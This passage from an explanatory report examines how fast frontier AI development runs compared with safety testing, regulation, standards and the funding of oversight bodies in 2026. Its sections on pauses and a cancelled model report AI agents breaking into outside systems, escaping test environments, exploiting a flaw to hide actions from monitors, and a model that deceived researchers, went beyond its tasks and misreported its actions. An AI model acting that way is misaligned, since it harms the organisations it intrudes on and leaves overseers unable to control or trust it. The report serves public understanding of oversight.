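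Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a model with undetected faults could undermine the work meant to find them. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". If that happens, a longer testing period would help less than it does now. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that faults could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

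US law requires companies to disclose material risks in a prospectus, and a long list protects them if shareholders sue later. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The warnings show that Anthropic and its lawyers consider it a realistic possibility that the company will release a model before its safeguards are ready, but they don't establish that it has already done so.

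David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety could fall behind. In the same document, Anthropic warns that without enough compute, it may be unable to train competitive models. Investors will probably notice a weak model long before they notice a weak safety test, so competitive pressure is easier to feel.

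Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model, including a competitor's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. It therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in two months. The first pause came after agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

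The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's systems, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the faults, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

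OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would have let agents hide their actions from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

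Neither pause set OpenAI back much. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, stopping all progress for two weeks would lose about half a point, and stopping it for 11 days would lose about 0.4. The actual loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI paused only some of its work. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause, and took first place.

### The model OpenAI did not release

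OpenAI gave up more by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had expected a major improvement, above all in tasks that the model carries out without human help. In tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done.

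OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 had been due. During that time Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic took first place. OpenAI might have kept the lead if it had released GPT-6.1 on schedule, but outsiders can't check because the model never received a public score.

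OpenAI says GPT-6.2 beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work, at a twentieth of the cost (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). OpenAI chose the comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an independent index. Still, the company was clearly competitive again within weeks.

Investors also stayed interested. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, up from $852 billion in March. It had reportedly sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September. The setbacks may have contributed to the lower figure, but so may Anthropic's success and the fall in technology shares in October. OpenAI also postponed its public listing until 2027.

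Segreto claims that developers that slow their releases lose customers within a quarter. OpenAI's case neither strongly supports this claim nor refutes it, because the delay was shorter than a quarter and the company has published no accounts for the period.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's pause had a similar cause. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. On August 31 it said in a post that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated settings in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, so other training could continue. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the next day and led the Epoch index by November. Its revenue also kept growing quickly, so the partial pause evidently did it no lasting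 harm.

Meta's delay is harder to assess. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the example supported his argument. It's unclear how long Meta held the model back, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was for safety or because the model needed more work.

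Meta also had less to lose from a delay than the leaders did. Muse Spark scored about 155 on the Epoch index in April, roughly three points behind the best model at the time, so Meta didn't give up first place by waiting a few weeks. The delay doesn't seem to have put investors off either, since Meta announced its $95 billion share plan the following month.

### Rivalry and the other explanations

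The pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. Two leading companies stopped valuable training, and OpenAI gave up a release while Google and Anthropic were catching up. No law required the decision on GPT-6.1, and it didn't depend on a rival stopping first.

But all of these companies paused or delayed only briefly, and the best-documented cases followed failures they could hardly ignore. Agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Customers would also notice GPT-6.1's faults, because a business doesn't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. Caution was mostly in the companies' commercial interest, so these cases are weak evidence that a developer would give up months of sales over a danger no customer had seen.

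In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expects market pressure to push companies into releasing models even when they privately think serious harm is probable. Another expects developers to restrain themselves to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. The events of 2026 fit the second prediction better than the first, but that may partly be because the public hears about cancelled models and rarely about tests that companies skipped.

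Ordinary technical and commercial problems also move release dates. A company short of compute may delay a model it can't serve to customers, and companies that receive the same new chips at about the same time may finish training at about the same time without reacting to one another. Weak results can make a company hurry, as the timing of Google's October announcement suggests. Similarly, people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks when they were behind. Regulation can also affect releases in particular markets. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines how far it explains why companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all.

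Competition has probably affected the wording of safety commitments most clearly, since the companies themselves cite rivals as a reason. It has plausibly shortened testing too, but more automation and smaller releases would also do that. The evidence that it affects exact launch dates is mostly coincidental timing. Incidents explain the pauses much better than anything competitors did.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how these pressures can combine in one release. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry. It is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened its filters. It made the model available to ordinary paying subscribers eight days after Anthropic's launch.

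## How long laws, standards and evaluations take compared with model development

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released a flagship model about once a month. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing an AI law to enforcing it against the companies that make such models. The law professor Gary Marchant and other scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law and oversight changing more slowly than the technology they cover. Regulators may then have to apply rules that weren't written for the new technology, or find that no rule covers it.

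### Too early or too late

Faster lawmaking would remove only part of the difficulty. Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to change. By the time the effects are visible, businesses and habits have formed around the technology and made it hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

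Researchers can't yet say what years of daily use of frontier AI will do to people. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases already come to $900.9 billion, so a rule that sharply cut the use of compute would now hurt suppliers and lenders as well as the developer, and all of them would have reason to oppose it.

Policymakers also have to decide how much evidence to wait for, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. They may lock in a measure that doesn't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Longer testing may not supply the missing evidence. According to the report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

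*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) finds many successes in about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, although the Collingridge dilemma, taken literally, implies that control always fails. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through exhaust fumes. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, even though the worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, because a few competent organisations ran the systems and built in several layers of protection. In early genetic engineering, scientists paused the riskiest experiments until they had assessed them.

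The record is worse for newly discovered kinds of harm, for harm that depends on how people choose to use a technology, and for loosely defined technologies that share one name. Parson put AI in the last group.

Frontier AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. A handful of companies train the largest models in enormous data centres, so regulators know where to find them. Regulators lose that advantage once a developer publishes an open-weight model. Some of the harms are familiar, such as fraud, which works much the same way whether or not AI wrote the message. The law can probably keep up with these much more easily than with new harms, such as models that hide their objectives from the people testing them.

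Parson also concedes that regulation usually lags even in the easy cases. Countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Catching up later counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Durations

The dates below come mostly from legal texts and official timelines. "High-risk" AI systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as some used in hiring or law enforcement. The journal figures are averages from Björk and Solomon's *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013), which found the shortest delays in chemistry and the longest in business and economics.

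| Process | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act becomes law | proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU enforcement on general-purpose models | proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
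| First technical standard for the EU AI Act | request, May 2023 | legal effect, October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| EU law postponing the high-risk duties | proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | legislature's vote, June 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 7 months |
| Illinois's duty to have independent audits | law takes effect, January 2027 | 2028 | at least 1 year |
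| Journal article | submission | publication | 9–18 months |
| Useful life of the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark | launch, July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

Negotiation accounts for only half of the time it will take for the AI Act's December 2027 duties to begin. The other half is the two years that lawmakers gave companies and authorities to prepare, plus a 16-month postponement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties, gives two reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

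The delay also exempts more products. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Fast development shortens this exemption, because a company that often redesigns its product will have to comply sooner.

### Why the standards were late

A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the EU AI Act. Without standards, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "quality management system" requires. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law.

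The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards were first due in April 2025 and that the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were then due to begin that same month, which would have left companies no time to apply the standards. The work was complex and unprecedented, people from more than 20 countries had to agree on it, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

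In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft standard could skip the final formal vote if it did well in the public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft skips the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version of the standard. Several committee members warned that the faster procedures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

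The first standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. It had no legal effect yet, because the Commission checks each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's official journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission listed EN 18286 on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

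EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first part of a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Little in such a standard depends on which model a company uses, so the three-year wait probably didn't make it much less useful. A standard that specified how to test a model for hacking ability would have been much more out of date after the same wait.

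These standards are for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about nine months and published in July 2025. A code has less legal weight than a recognised standard and needs approval from fewer parties.

### Fifteen doublings

Suppose a legislature takes five years, or 60 months, to propose a law, pass it and bring it into force. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months and at the more recent rate of four months, the time horizon would grow by:

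60 / 7 = 8.6 doublings, or about 380-fold

60 / 4 = 15 doublings, or 32,768-fold

If a model had a one-hour horizon when the process began, its successors could do 380-hour tasks by the end, equivalent to a little over two months of full-time work. At the faster rate, they could do tasks equivalent to about 16 years of full-time work.

Both numbers assume that growth stays constant for five years, so neither is a forecast. The supply of compute may slow growth, and AI's contribution to research may speed it up. The two rates differ by less than a factor of two, yet the results differ by a factor of 86, so even a small error in the rate makes the result unreliable. METR also has no test that could confirm a 16-year horizon.

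Even if the trend held, the calculation would not measure how much harm the models do, how widely people use them, or how much of the law has become obsolete. A duty to report a serious accident within 72 hours applies just as well to a model with a 380-hour horizon as to one with a one-hour horizon, but a rule that applied only above a certain score on a particular test could be out of date after two or three doublings. Lawmakers can conclude from the calculation that the models they regulate will differ greatly from the ones they studied.

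### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had yet solved, after which Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

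The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The first was on 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected set came 11 months after the launch and lasted about three months. Anyone who had waited for a reliable version before writing rules based on it would have had very little time to use it.

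METR's task suite, the best-known measure of what models can do, also became unable to measure the strongest models accurately. This lasted about six months, from METR's May warning about time horizons above 16 hours until the longer evaluations in November.

Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate, because people have to complete them first. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from sixteen hours, or two working days, to four months of full-time work in less than two years. One person's attempt at a task of that length would then take as long as the horizon takes to double, and hiring more people wouldn't shorten any single attempt. METR can use estimates or more open-ended evaluations instead, but the results are less precise.

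A test that every leading model passes can't rank them, but it can still inform some safety decisions. If the test measures hacking ability, for example, a regulator learns that all of those models need safeguards. A developer that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability has a bigger problem, because it needs a harder test that the model fails.

### Rules that last longer than models

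Lawmakers can avoid much of this by regulating purposes, outcomes and company procedures instead of particular models. On December 2, 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for this use, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A model doesn't break the rule just because it can produce such material.

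Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The legal requirement therefore rises as better safeguards become available, without anyone having to amend the law.

The ban also came quickly, taking effect about 11 months after the public outrage that led lawmakers to add it. Around the start of 2026, the chatbot Grok had briefly let people generate fake sexualised pictures, including of Sweden's deputy prime minister. This was one of Parson's easier cases, since people already understood how such pictures harm those shown in them.

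Enforcement was slower. Nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a *Politico* report relayed by UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. That same day, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep such apps off their services. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

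New York's RAISE Act doesn't name models either. It covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress.

A compute threshold still becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one just above the threshold today would need a third of that compute in a year and a ninth in two years, so the law would no longer cover it. The revenue threshold leaves out a small company with a very capable model.

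### Updating rules and acting in an emergency

One remedy is to let a regulator adjust the details. The European Commission can change the compute threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models through a delegated act, a rule it issues under powers given by Parliament and the national governments. New York's law lets a new state office, DIGIT, make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

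Parson argues that if governments have to act on weak evidence, they should be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more, and that technically competent bodies should have more authority to do so. The drawback, he acknowledges, is that this moves power from elected lawmakers to experts. Delegated rules can also be slow to take effect. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to write AI rules for machinery by delegated act, but the rules don't have to apply until August 2028.

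Some dangers need a response within days. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through the chatbot. The authority relied on a general privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned in Italy about four weeks later.

Newer laws are meant to alert authorities to problems in time. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). California allows 15 days for similar reports, and Illinois will add independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

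The EU's procedure looks slow compared with these. When national authorities ask the EU's AI Office to act against a system that only the office can supervise, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The time horizon could double while they wait. But no emergency order can recall an open-weight model, because copies will remain on other people's computers.

### Delays that technology didn't cause

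The AI Act offers some support for the view that AI moves too fast for law. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. But because the process was slow, they could make this correction before the Act became law.

Much of the delay elsewhere has little to do with technology. A government can choose a regulator without knowing what next year's models will be able to do. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint the bodies that supervise the AI Act, but fifteen months later Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't done so, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems while companies were pressing for a postponement, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses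 deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor negotiated changes before signing it six months later, and lawmakers approved those changes in March 2026. Eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the dispute over who should regulate AI and how strictly.

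The Digital Omnibus is the clearest evidence that legislatures can move faster. The EU passed this law amending the AI Act in eight months when enough governments and members of Parliament wanted it, though its best-known effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Amending a law is easier than writing a new one, so eight months isn't a fair target for every law. Still, the Omnibus suggests that political agreement matters at least as much as the speed of the technology.

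The speed of model development makes it hard to set rules that depend on detailed knowledge of what the newest models can do, such as tests and capability thresholds. It is a much weaker excuse for failing to appoint a regulator or publishing guidance late.

### Ethical work that can't be hurried

Some questions about AI can only be answered by waiting. In a randomised study published in March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and measured loneliness and emotional dependence. A four-week study can't show what happens after a year, or how a child who grows up with a chatbot will differ from one who doesn't. More money would pay for more participants, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to observe these effects.

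At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would launch about ten flagship models during a one-year study. The results would still be useful if the study covered something that successive models share, such as flattery or memory of past conversations. But a paper on one model's personality might come out after that model had been withdrawn. Peer review can add many more months. Researchers can publish a draft before review, but they risk spreading a mistake that reviewers would have caught.

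Public consultation takes time because people need to learn about a proposal, discuss it and find out how it affects them, and those without paid lobbyists usually need longest. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new EU ban for comment, with a deadline of January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban takes effect. If commenters find a serious problem, companies will already have designed their safeguards around the draft.

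Other ethical work can begin before a model exists. Philosophers, lawyers and the public can already discuss which uses are unacceptable, who should compensate victims, and how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Parson recommends disciplined speculation about how people might want to use a new capability, even before there is firm evidence of harm. Some of this effort will be wasted on capabilities that never arrive.

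Developers can also decide in advance which test results would stop a release. For example, before Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for biological risk, it could have published the score that would change its decision about that risk. This would have taken no extra time and made the score harder to adjust afterwards.

Before a launch, researchers can likewise design a study, get approval from an ethics board, recruit participants, and measure how people sleep, learn and spend their time. Without those measurements, they would have to rely on people's memories or find a comparable group that hasn't used the product, which gets harder as more people adopt it.

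## Who does the ethics and governance work, and with what money and access

A month's notice of a new model is little use to testers who lack free staff, money for compute or access to the model. If a developer announces a model three weeks before launch but gives outside testers access only in the last week, they have one week to test it, and less if they are still busy with another company's model.

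More frequent releases also leave the same staff less time for each model. A team of 50 evaluators testing every flagship model from the seven companies Segreto tracked, one after another, would have had 1,450 person-days for each model in 2024, when releases were 29 days apart. In 2026, with releases eight days apart, it would have 400, and it would need about 180 people to give each model as much attention as before. This calculation overstates the shortage somewhat, since evaluators can reuse tests.

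### About 1,100 people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2025, such as testing models or studying how they work inside. The equivalent of about 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

The count covers organisations that McAleese could identify as working on AI safety, and its staff numbers are estimates based largely on their websites. It misses many university researchers who do similar work under another name, and probably most of those who study bias or privacy. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people said the number was closer to 18. At a Cambridge institute listed with 25, a staff member thought only about a quarter of the work concerned the most advanced AI. The figures for developers look especially doubtful, since the count lists 40 technical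 staff at Anthropic and nobody in governance.

McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. Going from 100 to 500 non-technical staff in three years would mean growth of 71% a year, but the trend McAleese fitted to the non-technical organisations is about 30%, so much of the apparent jump probably comes from a more thorough search. Technical staff grew about 21% a year, and at that rate the imaginary team of 50 would have had 73 people after two years.

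Some of the most important outside reviewers are very small. METR had 31 people in the count and Redwood Research had 10.

### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), gets $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American agency's funding has not changed in three fiscal years.

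Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. Transformer's figure for the American budget includes half of a $10 million loan that the American centre is spreading over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

The gap between British and American funding may change. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026, though this can't be added to the annual figure without knowing how many years it covers. A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

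By the press estimate cited earlier, Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. The American centre's annual appropriation would pay for seven hours of that compute, and AISI's budget would pay for about two and a half days. Neither institute could afford to train a frontier model for its own research, but testing a finished model costs far less than making one, so the comparison doesn't show how much money they need.

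A fairer comparison would be with what developers spend on safety, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its compute goes to safety. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because a company could include work that also makes its products easier to sell.

### Donations that depend on AI shares

Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this to its readers. A change in the donor's priorities could therefore affect both a group that investigates AI companies and a publication that reports on them.

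Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the fund would sit inside the company, and that Anthropic had not decided how to govern it or who would receive its money when it announced the plan. The fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

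The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. A spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the foundation had distributed $855 million since March 2026, according to Al Bayan's *300 مليار دولار.. لماذا يتجه عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى الأعمال الخيرية؟*. The foundation lists "AI Resilience" as one of three priority programmes, alongside work such as curing diseases. In May it set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

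None of these totals is set aside for AI safety, and most of the money may go to health or poverty relief. But 1% of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would provide $112 million a year for AI safety, more than AISI's current budget.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the money won't arrive immediately. Donors will then have to find people who can use it well. A field of roughly 1,100 people can't absorb billions of dollars in a year or two without hiring many newcomers, whom experienced staff would have to train.

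Donations in shares also make safety work depend on how well the industry does. If AI shares fell sharply, charities could lose income just as developers were looking to cut costs. An organisation might hesitate to recommend a rule that would reduce its main donor's wealth, even if the donor never asked it to hold back.

### Competing with developers for staff

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress in July that the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more in private companies. He suggested short "tours of duty" in government. Ruoming Pang's reported $200 million package at Meta is an extreme example of the pay gap. Even spread over ten years, it would come to $20 million a year, twice the American centre's annual budget.

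Most safety researchers would never get such an offer, and some choose public work anyway. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, heads AI safety at the American centre. But the Census study found that industry pays more, so public employers probably have to rely heavily on researchers' sense of purpose.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director, a problem that higher pay would not have solved. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

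Public bodies also depend on developers for money and compute. The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI act as people intend, had £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's money pays for more research, but it also gives a government that wants such projects to continue a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

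Support can also come as access to models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that Britain is spending £165 million on a biosecurity initiative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies' contribution could exceed the government's on paper, though running a model costs its developer less than customers pay for it.

### What companies and universities study

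*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company papers focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

They also searched titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share:

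| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects account for 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Those shares make the neglect look slightly worse than it is, because safety and reliability work of any kind makes up only 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

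Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The commercial explanation fits the companies' record, which is best on accuracy, something customers notice. But universities, which have no products to protect, also published little on these subjects. Lack of data probably matters as well. Developers can see how people use their models and where the models fail, while outsiders rely on press reports and a few released collections of conversations.

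The keyword search is crude and would miss a paper about people falling in love with chatbots if its abstract used none of the chosen words. The study also leaves out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, which describe a good deal of safety testing.

To improve access, Strauss and colleagues propose that developers give approved researchers limited samples of privacy-protected usage records. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The researchers and companies would get some protection from lawsuits. Without it, records of a model's failures might be used as evidence against the developer that shared them.

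### Who can test a model and publish the results

Developers decide which private evaluators see an unreleased model and for how long. The Associated Press notes that they can limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. In 2025, some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the pace of research there, not checking one model before its release, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

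The kind of access evaluators get matters as much as how long they have it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, points out that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. A tester who sees only the booking will miss the mistake. Evaluators therefore need records of every step and time to read them.

AISI's work shows that an institute with access to models can produce useful findings without legal power. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that its American counterpart found. The developers wrote those reports, so they may omit other findings by either institute.

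A government can also stop its own public evaluator from publishing results. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already told it to take down an announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre still wasn't publishing assessments in November, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

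Governments have good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank could help criminals. But a complete halt also hides findings that would help other researchers without helping criminals. AI companies did not ask for this halt, and OpenAI had argued for preserving the centre's power and increasing its funding.

The centre's findings have not always influenced the government either. It seems to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before the administration used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which several senior officials and business leaders were trying to influence. Evaluators embedded inside a developer might see more than today's testers, but they could have the same problems with publication and influence.

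### Why some safety research happens inside developers

Investment in AI also pays for safety research, some of which needs a frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any university Strauss and colleagues studied. Citations measure influence rather than quality, and company papers generally attract more of them. Still, a researcher at a developer can change how a new model is trained, while an outsider usually must use the finished product or a smaller open-weight model.

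*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with two authors affiliated with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents can do some of this work. It covered ten faults that public benchmarks can measure: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

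For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Another system scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

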